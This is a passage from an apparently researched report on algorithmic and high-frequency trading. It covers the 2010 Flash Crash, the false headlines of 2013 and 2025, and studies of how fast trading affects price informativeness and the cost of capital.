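The researchers could not explain why the recovery took so long. If the episode had made United's shares harder to trade, buyers might have demanded a lower price, but the closing spread was close to normal on the following days and trading volume was, if anything, higher than expected. If investors had become unsure what to believe about the company, its price should have become more volatile and more prone to sharp falls, but after the first day it did not. Concern about banks might also have slowed the recovery, because the incident came a week before Lehman Brothers collapsed and United had financial ties to one of Lehman's main banks. However, adding the health of US banks to the model hardly changed the result.

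A shortage of patient buyers in a frightening week could have slowed the recovery, which would be consistent with Froot and colleagues' argument about short horizons, but this is a guess. Unrelated news about United could also have kept the price down for a few days, which is hard to rule out with only one incident.

### Learning which scores to trust

The two studies chose their cases differently, so they don't establish that markets correct small errors in seconds and large ones in days. The RavenPack study averages over every article of a given kind, including many that hardly moved the price, while the United incident attracted researchers because the price fell so dramatically. Together they show that a correction can be quick or slow, but they don't measure how often each happens.

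How easy the news was to check cannot be the whole explanation either. In Dugast and Foucault's model, quick, rough signals do lasting harm when better information is too expensive to produce. But traders could check a RavenPack score by reading the article, and by Monday afternoon they could check the United story just as easily.

RavenPack's users had the advantage of constant feedback. For each article, von Beschwitz and colleagues calculated how well the ratings had predicted two-minute price moves in the same industry over the previous six months. Where this record was one standard deviation better, a flagged rating's effect on the five-second price was 57% to 100% larger, depending on how finely they divided the industries. They found no such pattern before the launch. They infer that traders relied more on the ratings where the ratings had been accurate, either because their programs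 learned to or because people adjusted the programs. CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics* quotes the researchers' 2018 conclusion that the market is "quite resilient" to inaccurate ratings.

This kind of learning requires errors that are frequent and quickly exposed. RavenPack's subscribers could compare thousands of ratings with the prices that followed, but hardly any trader could have had a comparable record of old bankruptcy stories that resurfaced as new. Selling immediately on a bankruptcy report had probably worked almost every time before, so traders would have had no reason to distrust the rule based on past results.

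Feedback also corrects only the errors it measures, and two-minute price moves cannot reveal that a price stays wrong for months. In the earlier example of the company with unsold goods, a positive rating of the sales headline would have looked accurate, and traders who learned from that record would have relied more on such ratings.

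## Incident reports of false headlines and automated selling

The false United story of 2008 hurt one airline and its closest rivals. In three later incidents, the whole US stock market moved sharply within minutes and then moved most or all of the way back. The first, on May 6, 2010, happened without false news, after a fund company decided to sell and used a program that set the speed of selling by the wrong measure. The other two, in 2013 and 2025, each involved a false headline.

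### A program that followed volume

Investors were already worried about Europe, and the fund company wanted to protect the shares it held against a further fall in the market. It set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, and anyone who sells one gains if the index falls.

According to a joint report by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of all those traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

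Pacing sales to trading volume is normally sensible because a busy market usually has many buyers, and a seller who stays at 9% of the trading should not overwhelm them. But volume includes trades by buyers who don't intend to keep what they buy. If one fast trader buys a contract from the fund and sells it to a second, who sells it to a third, volume rises by three contracts and the market still has no lasting buyer. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, calls this "hot potato" volume and argues that it sped up the selling.

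Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times, including the program's own sale. Once the pace settles,

total volume = 10,000 + k × 0.09 × total volume.

| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,990 | 990 |
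| 5 | 18,180 | 1,640 |
| 8 | 35,710 | 3,210 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |

The number of lasting buyers is the same in every row. If each contract changes hands more than 11 times, the pace of selling never levels off, because each round adds enough volume to trigger a larger one. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the market's low point, or roughly 2,600 a minute.

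Fast traders produced a lot of volume that day without holding much. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but held few contracts, and classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. On May 6, these accounts made up about 29% of the volume, well over a million contracts, but together they never held more than about 4,000.

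While the price was falling, investors with longer horizons, as a group, sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Traders who could buy futures and sell the matching shares at the same time bought most of the excess, and their share sales would have spread the fall to the stock market.

### Thirty-six minutes in May

Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, explains how the investigators pieced the afternoon together. In Eastern time, his account and the joint report give this sequence:

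| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. |
| 2:40 | Buy orders waiting in the E-mini book are down to about 15,000 contracts, from 100,000 that morning. Prices begin to plunge. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini price steadies and then recovers. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes. |
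| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the fall. |

The E-mini fell about 5% in five minutes. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, reported that at the end of the fall several traders sold 1,100 contracts in total and pushed the price down 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second. Those contracts were worth less than $60 million, but selling them moved a price that tracks the whole American stock market.

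The usual measures gave almost no warning. Duffy notes that the spread stayed at its minimum of a quarter of a point for most of that hour. Berman adds that the number of orders close to the current price had been stable for most of the day, while the orders further away, which a large seller would need, were disappearing. Volume was very high, so a program that used it to estimate how easily it could sell would have rated conditions as excellent. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this was an extremal failure, because the link between volume and buyers broke in unusual conditions, and partly a causal one, because the program's own sales added to the volume it was following.

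Individual shares fell further than the index, some of them after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Procter & Gamble's shares fell 36%. They were down 23% a minute before their low and rose by more than a quarter in the five minutes after it.

Anyone with a rough idea of what Procter & Gamble was worth could have made a great deal of money by buying it, but for several minutes neither the fast trading programs nor the people who could judge its value were buying. Investigators asked trading firms why. Many had stopped trading because their systems had reached preset limits on risk or losses, or because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a fault in the data.

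### The exchange's objection

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, disputed the importance of the fund's order. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million. The program sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest, it accounted for less than 5% of all sales.

The 1.3% figure is not very informative, because a day's volume counts the same contract each time it changes hands. The 75,000 contracts sold were about 19 times the 4,000 that high-frequency traders were willing to hold. According to the joint report, the sale was the largest net change in any trader's daily E-mini position that year.

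The 5% figure is harder to dismiss, although the program's rule would produce it when trading volume was rising. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's. Still, other traders did at least 95% of the selling in the worst minutes. Berman answers that the order worked indirectly, by changing how other programs behaved, and that the effect took several minutes to spread. That seems to me a plausible account of the timing, but an indirect effect is much harder to prove than a direct one, since nobody can rerun the afternoon without the order.

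Besides the fund, a futures trader named Sarao was also a suspect. In 2015 the CFTC said he had contributed to the crash, and CME responded that it might review its position, according to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*.

### What high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders behaved differently during the crash. They estimated how these traders' holdings changed each second in relation to current and recent price changes over the three previous days, then checked whether that relationship shifted while prices were collapsing. It did not shift significantly for high-frequency traders, but it did for slower market makers.

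The study makes it unlikely that high-frequency traders started the crash, because the selling pressure came from longer-term investors and was many times larger than anything the fast accounts held. People often cite it as proof that high-frequency trading did not cause the crash, but these traders could have done harm even while behaving as usual. They bought at first as prices fell, then quickly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices dropped significantly further. The data also include only completed trades, so they can't be used to count the quotes these traders cancelled.

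High-frequency traders' usual behavior looks a lot like sniping. From May 3 to May 5, they made 34% of all purchases that took an offer at the best ask, but 58% of those that took the last 100 contracts before the ask rose. This is a good way to make money in an ordinary market, but it gives a trader no reason to buy and hold when everyone else is selling.

Stock market records support the same conclusion. Berman reports that 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume in shares that day, about as much as on the days around it. In the 15 minutes before the low, their liquidity-demanding orders shifted from an even mix of buying and selling to mostly selling. He concludes that these firms "did ride that wave down", and rejects the claims that they caused the crash or that they steadied prices.

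### The White House tweet

At 1:07:50 p.m. on April 23, 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. According to the Press Herald, the Dow Jones index fell 143 points, or about 1%, in two minutes, and shares lost $134 billion. Other estimates go up to $140 billion. Gold and government bonds rose as investors looked for safety.

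AP disowned the tweet within minutes, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen. The S&P 500 ended the day up 1.04%. Prices were wrong far too briefly to mislead a company deciding whether to build a factory, but some traders still lost money. The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013) reports that more than 620,000 E-mini contracts changed hands between 1:09 and 1:12. A fund that sold one contract 1% too low and bought it back after the recovery lost about $790 to whoever was on the other side.

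Experts immediately disagreed about who had sold first. Joe Saluzzi, a broker and critic of high-speed trading, blamed programs that read tweets. *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) quotes the media scholar Tero Karppi, who warned of "unpredictable consequences" when programs act on Twitter faster than people can respond. A program could easily have misread the tweet. Irene Aldridge, then a consultant on algorithmic trading, said most news-reading programs just counted positive and negative words. Ron Brown of Thomson Reuters, which sold machine-readable news, thought even the slowest computer would have noticed "explosions" and "Obama" alongside "White House".

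The best clue, however, suggests that people traded first. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market data firm Nanex, told Fortune (2013) that the first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. RavenPack's program needed about a third of a second to score an article, while 15 seconds is enough for a person to read a dozen words and press a button. Hunsader thinks people made the first trades and programs, which are built to follow the market, then joined in. This is one firm's reading of the data, and a program that waited for prices to confirm the news might also have taken 15 seconds. But the other opinions rest on little more than how fast the market fell.

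Some people did check before acting. A futures broker in Chicago said customers who had seen the tweet were calling for confirmation, and a gold trader in New York withdrew all his quotes when the price began to move strangely. Checking was easy, because the message had never appeared on AP's own newswire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out. But a trader could lose money by checking. If the explosions had been real, anyone who spent a minute looking at the newswire would have sold after everybody else. The traders who withdrew their quotes to be safe also left fewer buyers for those who were selling.

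### Ten minutes of a tariff pause

On the morning of April 7, 2025, US shares were falling heavily because of President Trump's new tariffs. Then a headline spread on the social network X saying that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had indicated that Trump was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs for every country except China. A television interviewer had asked Hassett about a pause that morning, but he had not said this.

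NBC News and NPR (2025) reconstructed the timing:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 | Start of a ten-minute period in which share values swing by $2.4 trillion |
| 10:11 | Earliest post of the headline that NBC News could find |
| 10:14 | The television channel CNBC mentions the headline on air |
| 10:18 | End of the ten-minute period |
| 10:20 | Reuters publishes a headline, citing CNBC |

The White House denied the report. PolitiFact found that CNBC corrected itself on air within about 20 minutes, and Reuters (2025) withdrew its story.

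Nobody has established where the headline came from. The earliest post Euronews (2025) detected was from an account with about 800 followers. NPR reports that an account called "Walter Bloomberg", which has over 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated the headline about a minute after it first appeared. The person behind the account that NBC News found said trading desks had been sending the headline around at 10:09, but NBC could not confirm this. If true, it would explain why the ten-minute period starts three minutes before the first known post. But shares might have begun to rebound for another reason, or the data firm that calculated the $2.4 trillion may have started counting from the lowest price.

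CNBC brought up the headline to explain why shares were rising. One anchor noted on air that the source was unclear, but another said, "I think we can go with this headline". Reuters then relied on CNBC. By 10:20, a trader could see a rising market, a television report and a news agency story that seemed to confirm one another, although all three may have depended on the same unverified post. A program that counted independent sources would probably have mistaken these for separate confirmations, as a person counting them would.

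It is hard to say how much of the buying was automated. MacDailyNews' *Wild stock swings amplified by headline-driven algorithmic trading bots, thin liquidity* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, blames programs that react to headlines, and NBC News also mentions them. Neither gives the programs' share of the trading. The known steps in the headline's spread through the media, however, involved hurried journalists.

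The swing was about 17 times as large in dollars as the one in 2013, partly because few people were willing to trade. Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil* reported that the E-mini order book collapsed over the two weeks before April 11, so an ordinary order would have moved prices much more than usual. Tariffs also affect what companies will earn for years, so a true report of a pause would have justified a large rise.

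Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause that excluded China. The headline misreported what Hassett had said but turned out to be a good forecast. That doesn't excuse the traders who bought on it, since hardly any of them could have known, but it makes the size of the pricing error less clear than in 2013. The President had not been injured then, so prices based on the report that he had been were wrong.

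### How long a delay would have to be

The 2010 crash offers some evidence that pausing trading can help. E-mini prices were falling rapidly before the five-second pause and steadied as soon as trading resumed. CME argues that the pause gave traders time to enter new orders. Prices may have been about to turn anyway, and a single pause is not enough evidence to tell. Many shares also kept falling while the E-mini recovered. Regulators responded by testing an automatic pause for any large company's share that moved 10% in five minutes, so the 1% fall in 2013 would have been far too small to trigger it.

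A delay of a few milliseconds, or even a full second, might end a sniping race, but false headlines take longer to correct. AP took a few minutes to disown the 2013 tweet, and CNBC took up to 20 minutes to correct its 2025 report, so both headlines would still have looked true when trading resumed. Even a long halt doesn't guarantee a full correction. Nasdaq stopped trading in United for over an hour in 2008, and the share price still stayed too low for days. Slower trading might have made these moves smaller by giving cautious traders time to join in, but we can't confirm this from the incidents because there is no comparison with slower trading.

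Incident reports are also a poor guide to how often such errors happen. Journalists reconstruct events minute by minute when a false headline moves the market, but rarely when traders ignore it. The Fiscal Times mentions several Twitter hoaxes in early 2013 that pushed down the shares of single companies, but nobody has counted the hoaxes that failed. In von Beschwitz and colleagues' much larger sample of wrongly scored articles, the average error was a tiny fraction of a percent.

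Social media posts now reach trading programs more directly than they did in 2013. Brown kept Twitter out of Thomson Reuters' machine-readable news because it contained too much noise and too little context. Truth Social's paid feed now bypasses that filter. If hackers took over one of the accounts it carries, a false post would reach trading programs with the account owner's credibility, before most people could read it.

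Neither of the false headlines needed much writing. A dozen words were enough in 2013 because they came from an account that traders trusted. The hedge fund manager Gautam Dhingra said the market would not have crashed if the tweet had come from him. In 2025 the earliest known posts came from obscure accounts, and the headline gained credibility as larger accounts and news organisations repeated it. Language models can now write convincing false news in any quantity. This would be most dangerous to traders who judge a report by how many places it appears in, because a forger could easily fill many of those places.

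## Long-run data on how well prices anticipate company earnings

How a company's share price moves around its next earnings report can show that analysts have stopped researching it, which exchange records cannot. If traders have already worked out most of what the report contains, the price moves in the weeks beforehand and barely reacts on the day. If nobody has done the research, most of the move comes at the announcement.

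### The price-jump ratio

Weller built a measure from this idea:

price-jump ratio = price move at the announcement / total price move from a month before it until just after it.

Both moves exclude the part explained by the wider market. The announcement move covers three trading days, from the day before the report to the day after.

Suppose a share rises by 10% in total. If 4 of the 10 percentage points come at the announcement, the ratio is 0.4, and the other 6 were already in the price. If 6 points come at the announcement instead, the ratio is 0.6, and only 4 were already in the price. The news and the final price are the same in both cases, but in the second, people who used the price in the preceding weeks relied on one that reflected a third less of the news.

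The ratio depends on how much the price moves when the company reports, regardless of how quickly it moves. In the unsold-goods example, the whole fall from $22 to $16 came when the company disclosed the problem, so the ratio is 1 even if the price fell within a millisecond.

The ratio can be misleading for a single report. If a share rises 2% in the weeks before the report and falls 1.9% on the day, the total move is 0.1% and the ratio is −19. Researchers therefore need thousands of reports. Weller used Securities and Exchange Commission trading data for 54,879 stock-quarters (one company's shares over three months) and found that prices anticipated earnings less when more of the trading was algorithmic. A rise of one standard deviation in algorithmic trading reduced the information in prices by 9% to 13%, up to a month before the scheduled report.

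Algorithmic traders favour some shares over others, so simply comparing shares could mislead. Weller therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects how much algorithmic trading a share attracts but should have no other link with the price-jump ratio. The instrument was the share's price some weeks earlier. US share prices mostly move in whole cents, and a cent is 0.1% of a $10 share but only 0.01% of a $100 share. A much smaller piece of news can therefore make a quote on the $100 share stale, which attracts snipers. Weller first predicted each share's algorithmic trading from its earlier price, along with company size, volatility and trading costs, then tested whether the predicted amount goes with a higher ratio.

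This works only if the share price affects the ratio in no other way, which no test can confirm. For example, a tick that is large relative to the price also changes what an analyst pays to trade. *Tick Size Tolls* (2018) examines a trial in which US regulators widened the tick for selected shares, and this trial avoids some of the problem.

Weller's measures of algorithmic trading, such as cancelled orders per trade and the fraction of trades below 100 shares, are also rough. Like the message counts in the New York autoquote study, they pick up programs that split large orders. Even buy-and-hold investors now use these programs, as Ibikunle explains in *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (International Banker, 2026).

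The lost anticipation may matter little in itself, because the earnings report is due within weeks and much of the missing information is therefore only foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2025), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, even find that traders spend too much on information as it becomes cheaper, so some reduction could save resources. Weller's result is more worrying as a possible sign that investors who give up on predicting next month's earnings also stop studying what a company will earn in five years, which no report will reveal soon.

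### Two kinds of fast trader

Ibikunle and colleagues repeated Weller's test, measuring liquidity-demanding and liquidity-supplying HFT separately. The Nasdaq records that identify HFT firms cover only 480 earnings reports, and a test on those alone gave no statistically significant result, so they relied on their machine-learning estimates for thousands of other shares.

The estimates average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts stock-days into groups using yes-or-no rules, such as whether the stock had more than a certain number of trades that day, and predicts the average HFT activity of each group. High trading volume predicts more HFT of both kinds, liquidity-supplying and liquidity-demanding. A deep order book predicts more liquidity supply, while orders that sweep several exchanges at once predict more liquidity demand.

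The estimates pass several reasonable tests. Both estimates fell for shares on the Amex exchange after it imposed a 700-microsecond delay in 2017, and both rose after Nasdaq sped up a data feed in 2011. In Paris, where records identify HFT firms until 2017, a model trained on 2009 data predicted HFT as well in 2017 as in 2010. But the method is much better at predicting which shares attract fast traders than when they do. Once each share's average and each day's average were removed, the Paris predictions explained less than half a percent of the remaining variation in HFT.

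When the two kinds of HFT are separated, a one-standard-deviation rise in liquidity-demanding HFT was associated with 18% less information acquisition before earnings reports, and the same rise in liquidity-supplying HFT with 9% more. A price-jump ratio of 0.5 would rise to 0.59 in the first case and fall to about 0.46 in the second. Weller's proxies rise with liquidity demand and fall with liquidity supply. On this reading, Weller mainly measured the effect of liquidity-demanding HFT, and the result does not apply to fast market makers.

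Trading costs probably explain part of the difference. Spreads are wider where there is more liquidity-demanding HFT and narrower where there is more liquidity-supplying HFT, and analysts who expect to pay more to trade have less reason to do research. When Ibikunle and colleagues stopped controlling for spreads, the price-jump ratio's link with liquidity-demanding HFT grew by 17% and its link with liquidity-supplying HFT grew by 34%, as expected if spreads account for part of the effect.

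The researchers also looked at informed trading itself, using a measure that others had derived from the filings of activist investors. These investors buy a large stake in a company to influence its management, and must then disclose their recent trades. They tend to buy patiently over the first 40 days of a 60-day window and hurry over the last 20. A one-standard-deviation increase in liquidity-demanding HFT was associated with 21% less patient informed trading, and the same increase in liquidity-supplying HFT with 9% more. For impatient trading, the figures were only 2% and 1%. Patient buyers leave limit orders in the book day after day, and fast traders can pick them off whenever news arrives. Hurried buyers avoid this risk by paying the spread to trade immediately.

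### One instrument for both kinds

These results are less independent of each other than they look. Ibikunle and colleagues used the same instrument, the share's earlier price, for both kinds of HFT. In the paper's units, a higher share price goes with 0.221 more liquidity demand and 0.453 less liquidity supply. The published coefficients imply that it also goes with a price-jump ratio about 0.104 higher. The two estimated effects are then

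demand: 0.104 / 0.221 = 0.47

supply: 0.104 / −0.453 = −0.23.

Both calculations rest on the one fact that expensive shares have higher price-jump ratios. The first attributes the whole difference to liquidity demand and the second attributes it all to liquidity supply, so if both matter, each estimate is too large. The two effects had to have opposite signs because expensive shares attract more of one kind of HFT and less of the other. The same reasoning applies to the estimates for spreads and patient trading, and to the finding that the signs were opposite in every year from 2010 to 2022.

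The researchers acknowledge that they had only one instrument and so had to run separate regressions for the two kinds of HFT. They also warn against treating the estimates as sharp causal effects. A check in their appendix gives better evidence for the split because it estimates both kinds jointly, using a method that needs no outside instrument. Liquidity demand was still associated with less anticipation and liquidity supply with more, and the relationship was stronger for demand. That method relies on HFT being harder to predict in some shares than in others, which is a weaker basis than a natural experiment. The split is plausible and fits the theory, but the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

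In the long panel, the average price-jump ratio rose from about 0.42 early in the 2010s to roughly 0.60 in 2019, almost the same change as in the worked example above. Over that decade, liquidity-demanding HFT grew from about 27% of volume to 31%, while liquidity-supplying HFT stayed near 19%. In 2020, liquidity-supplying HFT grew more sharply and the ratio fell. This pattern is what we would expect if demanding HFT raises the ratio and supplying HFT lowers it, but two series can easily both rise over ten years for unrelated reasons. Ibikunle and colleagues mention changes in disclosure, analyst coverage and passive ownership as other possible causes.

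### When HFT reached thirteen exchanges

An earnings report can be used to test how well a stock's price anticipated earnings over a few weeks. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness* (Gider, Schmickler and Westheide, 2021) tested how well prices anticipated earnings one to five years ahead, using companies on 18 stock markets from 1993 to 2012.

HFT reached 13 of these markets at different times, from the United States and Germany in 2003 to India in 2009. The researchers took these dates from earlier work based on sudden, lasting rises in cancelled orders or falls in trade size. The other five markets had no HFT in the period. Mainland China's two exchanges forbid traders to buy and sell a share on the same day, taxes on each trade made HFT nearly impossible in Hong Kong and South Korea, and high fees made it unprofitable in Singapore.

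For each market and year, Gider and colleagues asked whether companies with high share prices went on to earn more, using the method of Bai, Philippon and Savov. They fitted

future cash flow / assets = constant + b × log(market value / assets) + c × current cash flow / assets + industry effects.

Informativeness is b multiplied by the standard deviation of log(market value / assets). If companies priced one standard deviation above their peers later earn 3 cents more per dollar of assets, informativeness is 0.03. If prices add no information beyond current cash flow and industry, informativeness is zero.

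The researchers then compared the change in each market after HFT arrived with the change over the same years in markets without it. If informativeness fell from 0.03 to 0.02 in the first group while rising from 0.03 to 0.035 in the second, the estimated effect would be −0.015. The actual effects grew with the forecast horizon:

| Years ahead | Fall in informativeness about cash flow (standard deviations) |
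|---|---|
| 1 | Not distinguishable from zero |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.71 |

Prices also became worse at predicting company investment, by 0.27 standard deviations one year ahead and 0.61 five years ahead. If fast trading discourages research, the damage should appear at the longer horizon, because next year's cash flow is fairly easy to guess from this year's.

The estimated effects are hard to accept at face value. The fall at the two-year horizon equals 88% of average informativeness, so HFT would have removed nearly all of a typical market's ability to predict earnings that far ahead. It seems unlikely that demand for analysis collapsed across most of the world's large stock markets without anyone noticing, even though it can collapse in one step in Dugast and Foucault's model.

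Gider and colleagues tested several rival explanations. Exchange-traded funds, which usually track an index, spread in the same years. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for trading in the largest funds, and when they excluded the United States, where the funds grew most. The average size and age of listed companies did not change when HFT arrived. When the researchers assigned random starting dates for HFT in 1,000 trials, the average effect was close to zero. Before HFT arrived, informativeness had followed similar paths in the markets that adopted HFT and in those that had not.

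The financial crisis is harder to rule out. A price from 2005 has to predict cash flow in 2010, and few investors in 2005 foresaw the crisis. After India adopted HFT in 2009, the only markets left for comparison were the five without HFT, all of them in Asia. The researchers checked whether different exposure to crises could explain the results and concluded that this was unlikely, but statistical controls can't fully settle the question with 18 markets and one very large crisis.

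Fund managers' behaviour offers a second kind of evidence. Gider and colleagues measured how far mutual funds' holdings differed from owning every share in proportion to its market value. If two companies are equally large and a fund puts 70% of its money in one and 30% in the other, 20% of its portfolio departs from the market's weights. After HFT arrived, these deviations shrank by 0.39 standard deviations, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The funds' trading into and out of such positions fell by 0.68 standard deviations. Both changes suggest that managers were relying less on their own research, although the general shift towards index investing would have much the same effect.

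Company-specific price movements also became smaller, which the researchers interpreted as less company information reaching prices. That evidence is ambiguous, because Brogaard and colleagues found that fast traders on Nasdaq correct temporary pricing errors, which would also make these movements smaller. Spreads narrowed by about 11%, which normally counts as an improvement, but market makers also narrow their spreads when fewer of their customers know more than they do. Gider and colleagues consider it plausible that small investors trade more cheaply partly because well-informed ones have left.

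### Fifty years of American prices

In a published study using American data from 1960 to 2014, Bai and colleagues found that among comparable companies, share prices had become substantially better at predicting cash flows at medium and long horizons. If fast trading did so much harm, prices might be expected to have become worse over the long run. According to the abstract, the improvement was concentrated in growth companies and in shares with high turnover, traded options and many institutional owners, and fast traders like many of these shares.

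In December 2013, an earlier version of the paper, by the same three economists, reported no improvement since 1960. By April 2014 they had found an improvement at horizons of three to five years and no change at shorter ones. Researchers often revise their samples and methods, and the published version may well be the best, but a trend that depends on such choices cannot be very strong. It looks especially weak given that spending on price discovery grew from 0.3% of US output in 1980 to 1%.

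The conflict with Gider and colleagues is smaller than it seems. If the data end in 2014, the last price that can be compared with cash flow five years later is from 2009. Gider and colleagues date HFT's arrival in the United States to 2003, so only about 7 of the 50 years of prices come from the HFT era. The long-run change in informativeness also reflects much besides HFT. Cheaper computers and better accounts could have raised informativeness by 30% over half a century, even if HFT had prevented a further 10%. A long-run rise therefore shows that HFT did not undo all the other improvements, but it doesn't show whether HFT made prices more or less informative.

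Price informativeness can also change when investors know no more than before. Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022), in *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, derive how strongly a price responds to news about a company's cash flow:

response = r/(r − g) × fraction of the uncertainty that investors have removed.

Here r is one plus the interest rate and g is one plus the growth rate of dividends. With r = 1.05, the first term is 21 if dividends don't grow and 35 if they grow 2% a year. If investors have removed 40% of the uncertainty in both cases, the response rises from 8.4 to 14 without any extra research. Farboodi and colleagues used their model to separate the amount of data investors have from the effects of growth and volatility.

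They found that data on large, fast-growing companies had become far more abundant over the past half century, while data on most other companies had stagnated. They attribute this to large companies growing much larger, because knowledge is worth more to an investor who can take a bigger position. Suppose a fund buys 1% of a company and its research adds 1% to the return on that holding. The research earns $100,000 if the company is worth $1 billion, and $10 million if it is worth $100 billion. Analysts may therefore have neglected smaller companies for reasons unrelated to trading speed. But this explanation does not fit Gider and colleagues' results very well, because the fall they found was somewhat larger in big companies than in small ones.

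In a 2020 working paper, Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard studied analysts' forecasts instead of prices. They found that analysts with more access to alternative data, such as social media posts, made better short-term forecasts but worse long-term ones. Most such data concern the near future, so analysts had a reason to shift their effort there. socialscience.international's *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?* discusses their paper alongside the other two and argues that long-term information is more important for allocating resources. Its example is climate risk, which should affect where investors put their money decades ahead. The forecasts got worse at long horizons, as prices did in Gider and colleagues' study, but the cause was cheap data, which would have the same effect in a market where everybody traded slowly.

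### Investment and the cost of capital

Less informative prices do the most harm if they lead companies to make worse decisions. One way to check for this is to measure how much more a company invests when its share price is higher. If managers learn from the price, as in the earlier example of the planned factory, investment and share price should move together.

In a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, Yan (2019) found that algorithmic trading weakened the link between share prices and company investment, and that companies performed worse after periods of heavy algorithmic trading. In *The good and evil of algos*, Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev found these effects only with liquidity-demanding algorithms, while liquidity-supplying ones strengthened the link and improved performance. This agrees with the split in Ibikunle and colleagues' data, but the two papers are not fully independent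 because Rzayev is an author of both. The link is also an imperfect sign that managers learn from prices, because a high share price lets a company raise money for investment cheaply even if its managers learn nothing from it.

Trading speed could also change how much companies pay to raise capital. *Algorithmic trading and changes in firms' equity capital*, a study on the British government's website, describes one way this could happen. If fast firms drive out slower suppliers of liquidity, trading could dry up in a crisis, and long-term investors might then demand a higher return. In March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States, spreads on US shares roughly tripled. But Ibikunle and colleagues estimate that high-frequency trading that supplies liquidity peaked at 13% above its earlier average, so fast market makers seem to have stayed, even if they could not keep spreads down.

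Aquilina, Ibikunle and colleagues (2025), in *The speed premium*, measured the cost of equity, the yearly return that shareholders require, before and after Nasdaq made its systems faster in 2010. They matched 660 Nasdaq companies with similar ones on the New York Stock Exchange. The cost of equity rose by about 4.1% or 7.5% relative to its earlier level, depending on the formula. From an initial 5%, it would rise to about 5.2% or 5.4%. The price of a share that pays $1 a year forever would then fall from $20 to about $19.20 or $18.60, and a factory that was barely worth building would no longer be worth building.

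The average combines two opposite effects. Faster trading lowered the cost of equity for the most liquid shares, because investors accept a lower return on shares they can sell easily. It raised the cost for shares with a low beta. Beta measures how much a share tends to move when the market moves by 1%, and fast traders who react to the same market news make shares move together more. The version revised in October 2026 adds that low-beta companies cut their investment after the upgrade, while the most liquid ones invested relatively more.

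The researchers found the same pattern after a 2014 upgrade in Hong Kong. This is in some tension with Gider and colleagues, who treated Hong Kong up to 2012 as a market where taxes made HFT almost impossible.

Nobody observes the cost of equity directly. The simpler of the two formulas is

cost of equity = risk-free rate + beta × expected extra return on the market,

and the researchers estimated beta from daily price changes. Suppose a thinly traded share always ends up falling by 1% when the market does, but falls 0.7% on the same day and 0.3% on the next. Daily data give it a beta of 0.7. If faster trading moves the whole fall into the first day, its measured beta rises to 1, although a long-term owner bears the same risk as before. This could account for some of the measured increase, particularly as the effect was stronger in low-beta shares that were also illiquid.

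A change that exists only in the measurement can still affect investment if managers rely on the formula. *The Real Cost of Benchmarking* (Kontz and Hanson, 2025) found that a share's beta rises when the share joins a major index, because money that tracks the index then flows in and out of the share. Managers interpreted the higher beta as a higher cost of equity and invested less. If they respond the same way when faster trading raises beta, a company might cancel a factory only because its share price had started to follow the market within one day instead of two.

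## Experiments with people and language models trading under time pressure

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what an asset is worth, so researchers can measure any gap between price and value immediately instead of waiting years for company earnings. But the traders are usually students, trading for small sums in markets much simpler than real ones.

### Trading before the facts arrive

While a trader researches an asset, other people's trades may move its price. *The time cost of information in financial markets* (Kendall, 2018) treats these price movements as the cost of research. This cost is highest when the asset's value is most uncertain, so the model predicts that traders will learn the least at those times.

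That paper contains only a model, but *Rational and Heuristic-Driven Trading Panics in an Experimental Asset Market* (Kendall, 2015) had already tested a similar choice on 64 students at the University of British Columbia. Groups of eight traded an asset worth either 0 or 100 units. Each student started with a private clue about its value and had to buy or sell exactly once, in any of eight periods. Between periods everyone saw a public clue that was right 71% of the time, and a computer adjusted the price after every clue and trade. Students who waited until the eighth period learned the true value before trading.

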